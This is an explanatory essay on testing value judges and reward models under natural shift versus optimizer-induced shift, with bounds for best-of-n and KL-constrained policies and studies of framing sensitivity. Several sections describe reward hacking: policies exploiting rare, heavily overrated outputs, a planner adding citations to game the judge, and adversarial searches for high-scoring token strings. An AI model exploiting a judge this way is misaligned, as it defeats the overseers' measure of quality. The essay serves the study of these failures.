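# Natural distribution shift and optimizer-induced shift as tests of a value judge's robustness

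## What a value judge is and the two ways its inputs can change

A value judge is a model that scores a text, an action or an outcome by how good it is or how much people would approve of it. AI developers use value judges to grade chatbot answers, choose among drafts and supply the reward when training other models. A judge is robust if its scores stay accurate when its inputs no longer resemble those it was trained and tested on. This change in inputs is called distribution shift, and it can happen in two ways. The judge may encounter something new, such as a question from an unfamiliar field or in another language. Or someone may use the judge's scores to search for inputs it rates highly, which changes what the judge has to score. Training another model against the judge is a search of this kind, whereas most benchmarks for judges are fixed collections of examples selected without the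 help of the judge under test.

### The plan judge

Suppose a town has money for flood defences and many proposals for spending it. A language model, the plan judge, reads each proposal and returns a score. The score should reflect how much thoughtful people would approve of the plan if they knew the facts and had time to think.

A value judge is useful because nobody can measure approval on reflection directly. A real panel needs briefing papers, experts to question and several days, and its final opinion still only approximates what its members would think with every relevant fact and no deadline. If another model is drafting thousands of plans, no panel can keep up. The value judge therefore estimates the panel's opinion, which is itself an approximation of approval on reflection.

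The idea has precedents in AI safety. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would most consider good "upon reflection", and adds that both "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need formal definitions. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a set of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They found that the language models of the day had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict people's moral judgments, and suggested that such predictions might steer chatbots or eventually restrain agents that learn by trial and error. A later training scheme adds estimated approval to the reward. David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the AI earns a reward at each step for the outcome, often zero for intermediate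 steps, plus an approval reward for how much sense the step makes to humans in the long run.

### How a judge gets its scores, and how others search against them

Developers build judges in two main ways. A reward model learns from comparisons: annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the choices as well as they can. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices by

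$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the responses and $R$ is the score. If two flood plans score the same, the model predicts an even split between them; if one scores 2 points higher, it predicts that an annotator will choose that one about 88% of the time. Only differences count. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.1 means nothing until one knows what other plans get.

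An LLM judge is a general language model that receives its instructions in words ("rate this plan by whether informed people would approve") and writes out a grade or verdict. Some developers fine-tune these models for judging. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that LLM judges tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks, and that a common way to make their ratings more consistent is to turn the randomness of their output down to zero. The plan judge could be either an LLM judge or a dedicated reward model.

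The policy is the model whose outputs the judge scores. In the example, it is a planner, a language model that drafts flood plans. The simplest way to search against the judge is best-of-n, in which the planner drafts n plans, the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring plan is selected. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) classes this as policy optimization at inference time. That classification is useful because selection changes which plans come out, even though the planner's parameters stay the same.

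Reinforcement learning changes the planner itself. The planner writes drafts, the judge scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the planner's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more likely. This cycle repeats with the updated planner for thousands of batches or more. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

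To keep track of how far the planner has moved from its starting point, researchers use the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\big].$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw plans from the new planner $\pi$, work out how many times more probable each one is under $\pi$ than under the original planner $\pi_0$, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two planners write the same plans with the same frequencies, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula to put its experiments on a common axis. The formula gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so 60 times as many drafts add only about 4 nats. Reinforcement learning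 moves much further from $\pi_0$ because each step starts where the last one ended, and Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. They conclude that KL is a fair measure of the amount of search within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

Most RLHF systems also penalize the policy's KL by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for this penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already described the penalty as a way to stay in the range where the reward is valid. So people who trained language models against judges have assumed from early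 on that a judge is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on.

### One criterion for two kinds of shift

A shift in the judge's inputs is optimizer-induced if the judge's own scores influenced which inputs appeared, whether a person, a sampling procedure or a training run did the selecting. Otherwise, the shift is natural. The plan judge faces natural shift when a neighboring town submits proposals for school timetables, when a proposal arrives in Portuguese, or when an author describes the same sea wall by the homes it will fail to protect instead of the homes it will save.

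In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the judge's score $R$ helps determine which plans the judge will see next, because the ideal planner gives each plan $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "policy-induced distribution shift". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a related term, the reward-model generalization gap, for the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what usually happens when a reward model was trained only on responses from the initial policy. As the policy moves away from that starting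 point, the score keeps rising while quality as judged by humans stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

Research on image classifiers, which supplies some of the best evidence about robustness, classifies shifts by whether the images were modified. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if somebody altered them to test robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, draw a similar distinction and give lighting, geographic location and the crowdsourcing process as examples of natural variation. This distinction is less useful for a judge because it ignores whether the inputs were chosen using the model's outputs. Random noise counts as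 synthetic even though adding it requires no classifier, and unmodified photographs count as natural even if they were selected as the one in twenty that a classifier gets wrong.

By the criterion of influence, the common test conditions form a rough scale:

| Condition | With the plan judge | Part played by the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Typing errors and missing words, scattered by chance | None |
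| Natural examples filtered for being hard | Real proposals that an older judge got wrong | None directly, though the older judge may share the new one's faults |
| The worst of many ordinary framings | Twenty fair descriptions of one sea wall, of which the tester keeps the one the judge handles worst | They pick from a short list of ordinary texts |
| Best-of-n | The highest scorer among n drafts | They pick from as many drafts as the planner can write |
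| Reinforcement learning | A planner after thousands of updates | They reshape the source of the drafts |
| Purpose-built attacker | A program that rewrites a bad plan until it scores well | They guide every edit |

Cases in the middle of the scale can be classified either way. Taori and colleagues took video frames that look alike to a human and scored each classifier on its worst frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood. They call this natural shift because the frames are unmodified, but it is also a small search, since the test frame was picked according to the classifier's own mistakes. When a test set is filtered for difficulty, its classification depends on which model found the examples difficult. ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that a classifier called ResNet-50 got wrong, was selected directly against ResNet-50 and only indirectly against other models.

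Finding the worst frame in the video test also requires knowing the right answer, while best-of-n needs only the judge's score. Because best-of-n selects for high scores, it will favor plans that the judge overrates and pass over those it underrates. A judge that unfairly marks down every plan in Portuguese does badly on a natural test, but the only way a planner can exploit that fault is by writing in English.

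The order of the rows is also not strict. A short training run under a heavy KL penalty may put less strain on a judge than best-of-60,000. An attacker does not need to make large changes either. In some of the adversarial images tested by Taori and colleagues, no pixel value changes by more than 2 parts in 255. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

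### What a passed test would have to predict

Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models under both kinds of shift. They trained the models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. To test natural shift, they applied the models to summaries of news articles, which the models had never seen. The larger model agreed with the human labelers 66.5% of the time and a smaller version 62.4%. The labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the larger model was about as good as another labeler. To test optimizer-induced shift, they trained a range of policies against a reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but harder optimization made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers'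 preferences.

Despite this result, natural robustness may still be a useful guide to robustness under search. The reward model that failed under search was an earlier version than the one with the 66.5% result. More importantly, even a single judge that passed one test and failed the other wouldn't show whether judges that transfer better to news also withstand more optimization by a policy.

The question is whether, across many plan judges, those that agree best with the panel on new domains, languages and framings also tend to withstand more search, and up to what strength of search. A test would measure each judge's agreement with the panel on these natural inputs, then have a planner search against the judge increasingly hard and record where the panel's approval stops rising along with the score. The relationship might well hold at best-of-16 but not at best-of-10,000. Strength has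 to mean n for best-of-n, or KL within a single training method, for the reason Gao and colleagues give. A correlation could also appear merely because some judges are more accurate everywhere, which is why Taori and colleagues count as robustness only the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

Robustness doesn't establish that the judge's values are right. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the reward model and the labels it learned from and the gap between those labels and what people actually want. Their experiments concern only the first gap, since a large reward model stands in for the humans and its scores are defined as the truth. The plan judge's robustness is likewise relative to a gold standard, the verdicts of a panel whose members somebody has to choose. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists different things a model might stand for,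 such as the views of the average person, the views of experts, what citizens agree on democratically, basic rights, and the needs of the people most at risk. These can conflict. If the panel approves a plan that puts the flood basin where an unpopular minority lives, a judge that scores the plan highly in every language and keeps tracking the panel however hard the planner searches is robust, even though the plan is unjust.

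For tasks on which people disagree, Stiennon and colleagues recommend including members of the affected groups in defining good behaviour and hiring them as labelers. Doing this for the plan judge would change the panel and therefore the gold standard, so the old robustness results might not hold under the new standard.

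## Why a judge can pass on sampled inputs and fail under search

Suppose the panel's verdicts are correct and the plan judge has just passed a natural test. The testers sampled 3,000 of the planner's drafts, had the panel score each one, and found no errors, where an error is a plan that the judge scores above the panel by more than a margin fixed in advance. Let p be the probability that a draft from the planner is an error. How much can we infer from the test result about the judge's reliability when a planner searches against it?

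### What 3,000 clean items rule out

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent drafts is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the test gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean items.)

A judge that wrongly overrates 1 draft in 10,000 is well within that bound. It gets through a 3,000-draft test without an error about 74% of the time, since $0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.74$. But if the planner writes 10,000 drafts, the chance that the judge overrates at least one is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%.

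An overrated draft is selected only if it outscores every other draft. Suppose the judge scores all the others correctly, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 10,000 such drafts will score around 3.8. A mediocre draft that the judge overrates by 2 points won't be selected, because about 230 others score above 2. If the judge overrates it by 6 points, it will be selected nearly every time it appears. The 63% is therefore the chance of a bad selection only when the error is large enough to lift a bad draft above the best correctly scored one, whose score rises as n grows. Small errors can still change which of two drafts near the top is selected, but they do little harm there.

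The arithmetic also holds only if the panel's verdicts are exact. If the labels were as noisy as those in the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, counting disagreements could not reveal a 1-in-10,000 error.

### The guarantee for best-of-n

A natural test does offer some protection. Best-of-n can only return an error if at least one of the n drafts is an error, so

$$P(\text{selected plan is an error}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

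Sriraman and Block (2026) get the same factor of n with a more general argument in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Best-of-n never makes any output more than n times as likely as it was before, so it can't increase any average error by more than a factor of n. They apply this to pairwise error, which is how often the judge is wrong about which of two typical responses is better.

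With 3,000 clean items, the simple bound np on the selected plan's error rate is about 1.6% at best-of-16 and about 10% at best-of-100. At best-of-1,000 it reaches 100% and is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error rate below ε requires about 3n/ε clean items. For ε = 5%, that is 960 items at best-of-16, which is feasible for a town, and 600,000 at best-of-10,000.

The test items must come from the same planner and the same kinds of prompt that the search will use. If the search is over flood plans, for example, the judge's error-free results on school timetables can't be used in the formula.

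A judge's reliability under search also depends on how its errors are spread across prompts. Suppose one judge overrates every draft for 1 prompt in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect. Its error rate stays at 1 prompt in 10,000 no matter how many drafts it chooses from. Suppose a second judge overrates 1 in 10,000 drafts for every prompt, and scores those drafts above all others. With best-of-10,000 selection, it errs on 63% of prompts. A test with one draft per prompt gives the same expected result for both judges, so telling them apart takes many drafts for the same prompt.

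One can also search widely without increasing the error bound by the full factor of n. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N drafts and returning a random one from the top N/M. If the planner writes 10,000 drafts and the town picks at random from the best 625, no plan is more than 16 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draft. The error bound stays at 16p even if the planner writes more drafts, as long as the town picks from the same top fraction. The drawback is a lower score. The judge ranks a plan chosen this way above a random draft about 97% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the top scorer of 10,000.

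### From best-of-n to any policy

Reinforcement learning has no n, so a general bound has to use the KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the usual best-of-n formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound on the KL and not always its exact value. In their simplest counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. The KL can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats however large n gets, but the formula grows without limit. The gap between the formula and the KL is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For long texts δ is tiny, so the formula is nearly exact, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for language models.

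Now take any policy π, however somebody produced it, and let q be the share of its outputs that are errors. Sort all outputs into two bins, errors and everything else. Merging outputs into bins can't increase KL divergence, so

$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) \;\ge\; q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side equals $q\log(1/p) + (1-q)\log\frac{1}{1-p} - h(q)$, where $h(q) = -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and h(q) is never more than log 2. Dropping the first and replacing the second leaves

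$$q \;\le\; \frac{D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \log 2}{\log(1/p)}.$$

For p = 1/10,000 the denominator is 9.21. At a KL of 5 nats the bound on the error rate is 5.69/9.21, or about 0.62. At 10 nats it is 1.16, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The error rate can actually reach 1 within 10 nats, since a policy that writes only errors, in their original proportions, is 9.21 nats from the original planner.

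The 62% bound at 5 nats is also nearly attainable. A policy that puts 61.5% of its probability on errors, and keeps the planner's relative probabilities among errors and among other plans, has a KL of 5 nats from the planner. Training with a KL penalty leads to exactly this policy if the judge gives all errors one score and all other plans a lower one, with a gap of about 9.7 times the penalty coefficient β. With β = 0.2, that gap is about 1.9 points.

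| Search against the judge | KL (nats) | Error rate at most, if p = 1/10,000 | Error rate at most, after 3,000 clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Best-of-400 | 5.0 | 3.9% | 33% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | no useful bound |
| Any policy | 5 | 62% | 82% |
| Any policy | 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Best-of-400 and the arbitrary policy in the fourth row are equally far from the planner by KL, yet their bounds differ by a factor of 16. Best-of-400 can make an error at most 400 times as likely as it is under the planner. KL only limits the average log-ratio, so a policy can use its whole KL budget to make a few plans thousands of times as likely. This is one reason to follow Gao and colleagues in not comparing search methods by KL. The two methods can be more similar than they are here. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that,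 under its assumptions and for long outputs, best-of-n with n equal to the exponential of the KL budget behaves roughly like the best KL-constrained policy. The rare, sharply overrated plans in the example are a harsher case, and a tester can't assume they are absent.

A planner can also move 10 nats through small changes. KL adds up over tokens (the word-pieces a language model writes one at a time), so a shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token plan.

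### Where the test distribution gives out

The bound gives no guarantee once the KL reaches log(1/p) − log 2, and the number of test items limits how well the tester can know p. With 3,000 clean items, the guarantee ends at about 6.2 nats. Testing ten times as many extends it by only 2.3 nats. Covering a policy 50 nats away would require more than $10^{22}$ clean items.

Beyond that point, even an unlimited sample may not reveal a bad judge. Two judges could give identical scores to every plan the planner would write in practice and opposite scores to everything else. No test on the planner's drafts, however large, can tell them apart. The difference is harmless if the search stays within those drafts, but outside them one judge may be excellent and the other disastrous. A lobbyist who writes his own proposal, or a program that edits text token by token, isn't sampling from the planner. Where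 the original planner gives such texts probability zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the formula is uninformative.

Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated attack to search for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model, so best-of-n would need around $10^{582}$ drafts to find it. Its score was modest, but it shows that a directed search can reach inputs far outside those a natural test would sample.

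There is some evidence that many failures under attack lie outside the range of natural inputs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on a controlled visual problem. Unconstrained attacks found errors almost everywhere, often obvious ones. Confining the attacks to the data manifold, roughly the images that the problem can produce, reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and those that remained tended to be hard cases near the true boundary between classes. This is encouraging for a judge that scores only ordinary drafts, but the result comes from one artificial problem, and nobody knows how to define the equivalent set of natural flood plans.

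### Random changes and directed changes

A test can use inputs from outside the original distribution and still miss failures that a search would find. Testers often add random noise to the inputs, but for geometric reasons, a judge's robustness to random noise is only weak evidence of its robustness to directed changes.

Consider a linear classifier, which accepts an input x if $w\cdot x + b$ is positive. The shortest change that flips the verdict points straight along w. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length counts. The noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to have the same effect. With d = 10,000 the factor is about 100. If a directed change of length 1 flips the verdict, it need move each coordinate by only 0.01 or so when w is spread evenly, while random noise has to move each by about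 1. (For a single random direction the factor varies a good deal: it lies below 51 about one time in twenty and above 1,600 equally often.)

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the case between a random change and the worst-case change. They chose m directions at random and looked for the worst change that uses only those. This change has to be √(d/m) times as long as the overall worst case. With d = 10,000, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions (m = 100) needs a change only 10 times as long as the worst case, compared with 100 times for a single random direction.

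Real classifiers aren't linear, but the same paper proves a similar result for any classifier whose boundary is flat enough near the input. The researchers tested four image-classifying setups on 1,000 images each, with m as low as 1% of d. The average change needed to change the label was within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction. In one demonstration, they changed a picture only by overlaying faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and still found a version that looked the same to a human but got the wrong label.

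Noise tests give some information about how far an attacker must move an input to cause an error. For a linear classifier under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, an error rate of 1% means that the boundary is 2.3σ away, and an error rate of one in a million means that it is 4.8σ away. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold therefore only roughly doubles the distance an attacker must cover. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that even image models trained on noise misclassify some random perturbations of most test images.

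The reason behind the number √d, that random effects partly cancel while chosen effects add up, also applies to text. The number itself doesn't carry over, because a sentence can't change by 0.01, there is no agreed distance between two flood plans, and most points in a language model's internal space correspond to no text. Suppose a plan has 100 places where two wordings are equally good, but one raises the judge's score by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1. If the planner picks wordings by coin toss, the score typically moves by about 1 point. The best of 10,000 random versions gains a little under 4 points. An editor who tries both wordings at each place and keeps the higher-scoring one gains the full 10 points after about 100 extra calls to the judge, and the plan is no better than before. Effects in a real judge won't add so neatly, so the editor may gain less or more.

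High accuracy on sampled inputs doesn't protect a judge from failing under search. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The vertical images are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness gets every image right without using the line's direction, and an imperceptible change in brightness changes its answer. In text, citing a hydrology report could play the same role as brightness. If good plans cite one and bad plans don't, a judge that checks only for the citation passes every test on natural plans, but fails once a planner learns to add the citation to every plan.

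### How large the errors are

So far we have considered only whether the judge misjudges a plan. The size of the error also matters under search, because it selects the plans that the judge overestimates most.

Kwa and colleagues write the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error. Whether the judge holds up under search depends on how quickly large values of X become rare. With a light tail, such as that of the bell curve, their probability falls at least exponentially. With a heavy tail, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are uncommon but far more likely than under a light tail.

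When the judge's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the original planner. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. One planner draft in 100 million then has an error above 10,000, and such errors average 20,000. A policy that produces one of these drafts in every 1,000 outputs and otherwise writes as before raises its average score by 20 points, with a KL from the original planner of about 0.01 nats. True quality barely changes, because 999 plans in 1,000 are written as before. By choosing rarer and larger errors, the policy can raise the score without limit while pushing the KL toward zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

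This is consistent with the earlier bound, which limits how often a policy makes errors but not how large they are. A KL penalty does, however, limit the damage when errors are light-tailed. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average error by at most √(2K), which is about 3.2 points at 5 nats and 4.5 at 10.

The tail of X also determines how strongly a very high score indicates a good plan. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a plan that scores 8 points above average is, on average, 4 points better than average, and harder selection keeps finding better plans. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the expected quality of the winner falls back to that of an average plan as selection gets harder.

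The evidence from actual judges favours light-tailed errors, but it concerns the judges' scores, and nobody observed the errors directly. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

The reassuring theorem requires the judge's error to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is independent, because independence should have prevented the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. One of Kwa and colleagues' examples shows how little dependence it takes for the guarantee to fail. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution. For middling plans, with V between −1 and 1, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 2, and for all others the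 judge is exact. The judge is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a score above 6 is roughly a million times as likely to come from a middling plan with a lucky error as from a plan that deserves it. Even if the town requires a higher score, the winner is almost certain to be a middling plan.

A judge's average error on typical drafts therefore doesn't determine how well selection will work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* using regret, the true quality lost compared with a good alternative policy. Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs. For any small ε and any n, there are cases in which best-of-n has regret of at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors and until the loss reaches the top of the quality scale.

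A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose plan quality ranges from 0 to 1. Nearly all the planner's drafts are worth 0.99, and the judge scores them correctly. One in 10,000 is worth 0, and the judge scores it 1. The mean squared error is 1/10,000, so the root-mean-square error ε is 0.01, which would look excellent in an evaluation. Yet best-of-10,000 picks a worthless plan 63% of the time, and the expected quality of the selected plan is 0.36, compared with about 0.99 for the first draft. In general, an error that occurs once in n drafts can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ without raising the root-mean-square error above ε, and best-of-n will probably find it.

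This theorem shows what can happen, and many judges with the same ε will do fine. But it means that low average error alone can't guarantee low regret under heavy selection. Part of the problem is specific to best-of-n. Huang and colleagues give a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, but they also prove that no rule can avoid a loss proportional to ε, multiplied by a factor that measures how poorly the original model covers the good answers.

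Sriraman and Block object to measuring regret in average quality because people usually train and evaluate reward models by comparisons, where the size of a win has no clear meaning. If one counts only how often the selected response beats a typical one, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method, although it still gets worse when n is too large. Win rate is a reasonable measure for chatbot answers, but for the plan judge the size of the errors has to count, because a flood plan could win 99 comparisons in 100 and let the town flood in the other case.

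## How to test a judge on new domains, languages and framings

In a natural-shift test, testers take inputs the judge has already scored, alter them in planned ways and count how many verdicts change. To test the plan judge, the town might take 400 real flood plans that the panel has judged and write several versions of each.

The count can mislead in both directions. A verdict may change because the judge wavers on that plan anyway, or because the rewriting altered the plan's merits along with its wording. A verdict may also stay the same because the judge takes almost nothing from the plan. To separate these cases, the tester should:

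1. list the changes, and write down for each one whether the verdict should change;
2. build versions that differ from the original in that respect only;
3. run the judge on identical copies to see how often it disagrees with itself;
4. add versions that reverse the moral content, which should change many verdicts;
5. report flip rates and accuracy drops next to the figure for identical copies.

### Deciding which changes should matter

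| Change | With the plan judge | The verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | The consultation took place on a Tuesday, not a Thursday | Stay the same |
| Paraphrase | The same claims in other words | Stay the same |
| Point of view | "We propose a sea wall" becomes "The council proposes a sea wall" | Stay the same |
| Language | The same plan in Portuguese | Stay the same |
| Polarity of the question | "The town should build this" becomes "The town should not build this" | Switch between agree and disagree |
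| Reversed content | The wall sends water toward the hospital instead of away from it | Usually change |
| Added opinion | "Most residents I spoke to like it" | Unclear |

The tester should fill in the last column before running the judge, because people can find a reason for almost any result afterwards.

Added opinions are hard to classify because what other people think is weak evidence about a plan. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a language model write 11 altered versions of each post, six of which added a cue meant to sway the reader. A line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The researchers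 leave open whether this was an error or a sensible response to what the narrator's friends think.

Another cue turned models against the person it was meant to favor. A man wrote that he had tried to talk his girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, out of a cup of tea. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the question at the end of his post, three of four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. But the edit also removed his doubt, and some people would count that doubt in his favor. A test should count flips like these separately from flips under changes that plainly shouldn't matter.

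Changing the polarity of the question is a cleaner test, because the tester knows in advance how the answer should change. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal, worded once with "should" and once with "should not". In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might spare his daughter a permanent disability. A judge that agrees he should rob it must disagree that he should not, so over many samples the two agreement rates should total about 100%. They totaled 92% for the eight US commercial models and 116% for the four Chinese models. The total was only 46% for the four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which rejected both sentences about three times in four.

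Someone who thinks an act is allowed but not required could reject both sentences without contradiction. This view doesn't seem to explain the result, because human coders who read 198 of the responses found only one that expressed it.

### Building matched versions

A language model can rewrite hundreds of plans cheaply, but it should be a different model from the judge, in case the judge favors its own style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a rewriting model that took no part in the judging, and two people checked 100 of its altered posts. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100, and 94% passed every check, including checks for unintended changes and unnatural text.

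Even so, the point-of-view rewrites changed more than just the point of view. They flipped 24.3% of verdicts, the most of any type of rewrite in the study. Those that retold the story in the third person flipped 27.3%. The others stayed in the first person, like the original posts, but dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", and they flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore appears without any change in who tells the story.

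The prompt may account for part of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mention evaluation prompts tailored to each format in one passage and identical instructions in another. In their separate tests on unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) changed 22.5%. Both figures come from a sample with equal numbers of four types of verdict. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable, so prompt changes would probably flip fewer verdicts there.

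For the plan judge, the tester should keep the prompt fixed while varying the plans, then keep the plans fixed while varying the prompt. Otherwise, a judge that is sensitive to the order of its instructions will appear to be sensitive to who narrates a plan.

### Measuring the judge's disagreement with itself

LLM judges can give different answers to the same input because language models usually sample their output at random. If a judge accepts a borderline plan in 90% of runs, two runs on the same plan disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who reworded the plan without also repeating runs on the original wording would attribute all of these disagreements to the rewording.

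Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every original post three times through each of four models and took the most common verdict as the reference. They then compared 129,156 verdicts on altered posts with that reference. Surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The three runs on the original posts disagreed 8.3% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the surface flips are largely within the noise.

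However, these two percentages measure different things. An altered post gets one chance to depart from the reference, while three runs get several chances to disagree with one another. Suppose a judge wavers between two verdicts on a post and gives the less common one with probability $e$. Three runs then fail to agree with probability

$$3e(1-e),$$

while a fourth run on the same post departs from the majority of the first three with probability

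$$e + (3e^2 - 2e^3)(1-2e).$$

The second expression is between one third and two thirds of the first, depending on $e$. So the repeat rate to compare with 7.5% is roughly 3% to 6%. The last column of this table applies the same conversion to each model.

| Model | Flips, surface edits | Flips, point of view | Posts without three identical verdicts | Estimated flips on an identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
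| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

DeepSeek's surface flips could be noise, but most of GPT-4.1's probably aren't. The surface effect is still small compared with the point-of-view effect, which is well above the noise for every model. A tester can avoid the conversion by running the original a fourth time and comparing that run with the reference in the same way as the altered copy.

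Setting the judge's randomness to zero makes nearly all repeats identical, but verdicts on borderline plans remain fragile. A judge that would accept a plan in 51% of ordinary runs may now accept it every time, then reject it after a trivial edit. When Elkins and Chun reran seven of their models without randomness, sensitivity to framing increased, although they are more confident in the direction of that result than in its size. Repeats at ordinary randomness also show which verdicts are fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts 15 times each and found that posts on which a model nearly always gave the same verdict had a predicted flip rate of 15–25% when altered, compared with 35–55% for posts on which its verdicts varied a lot.

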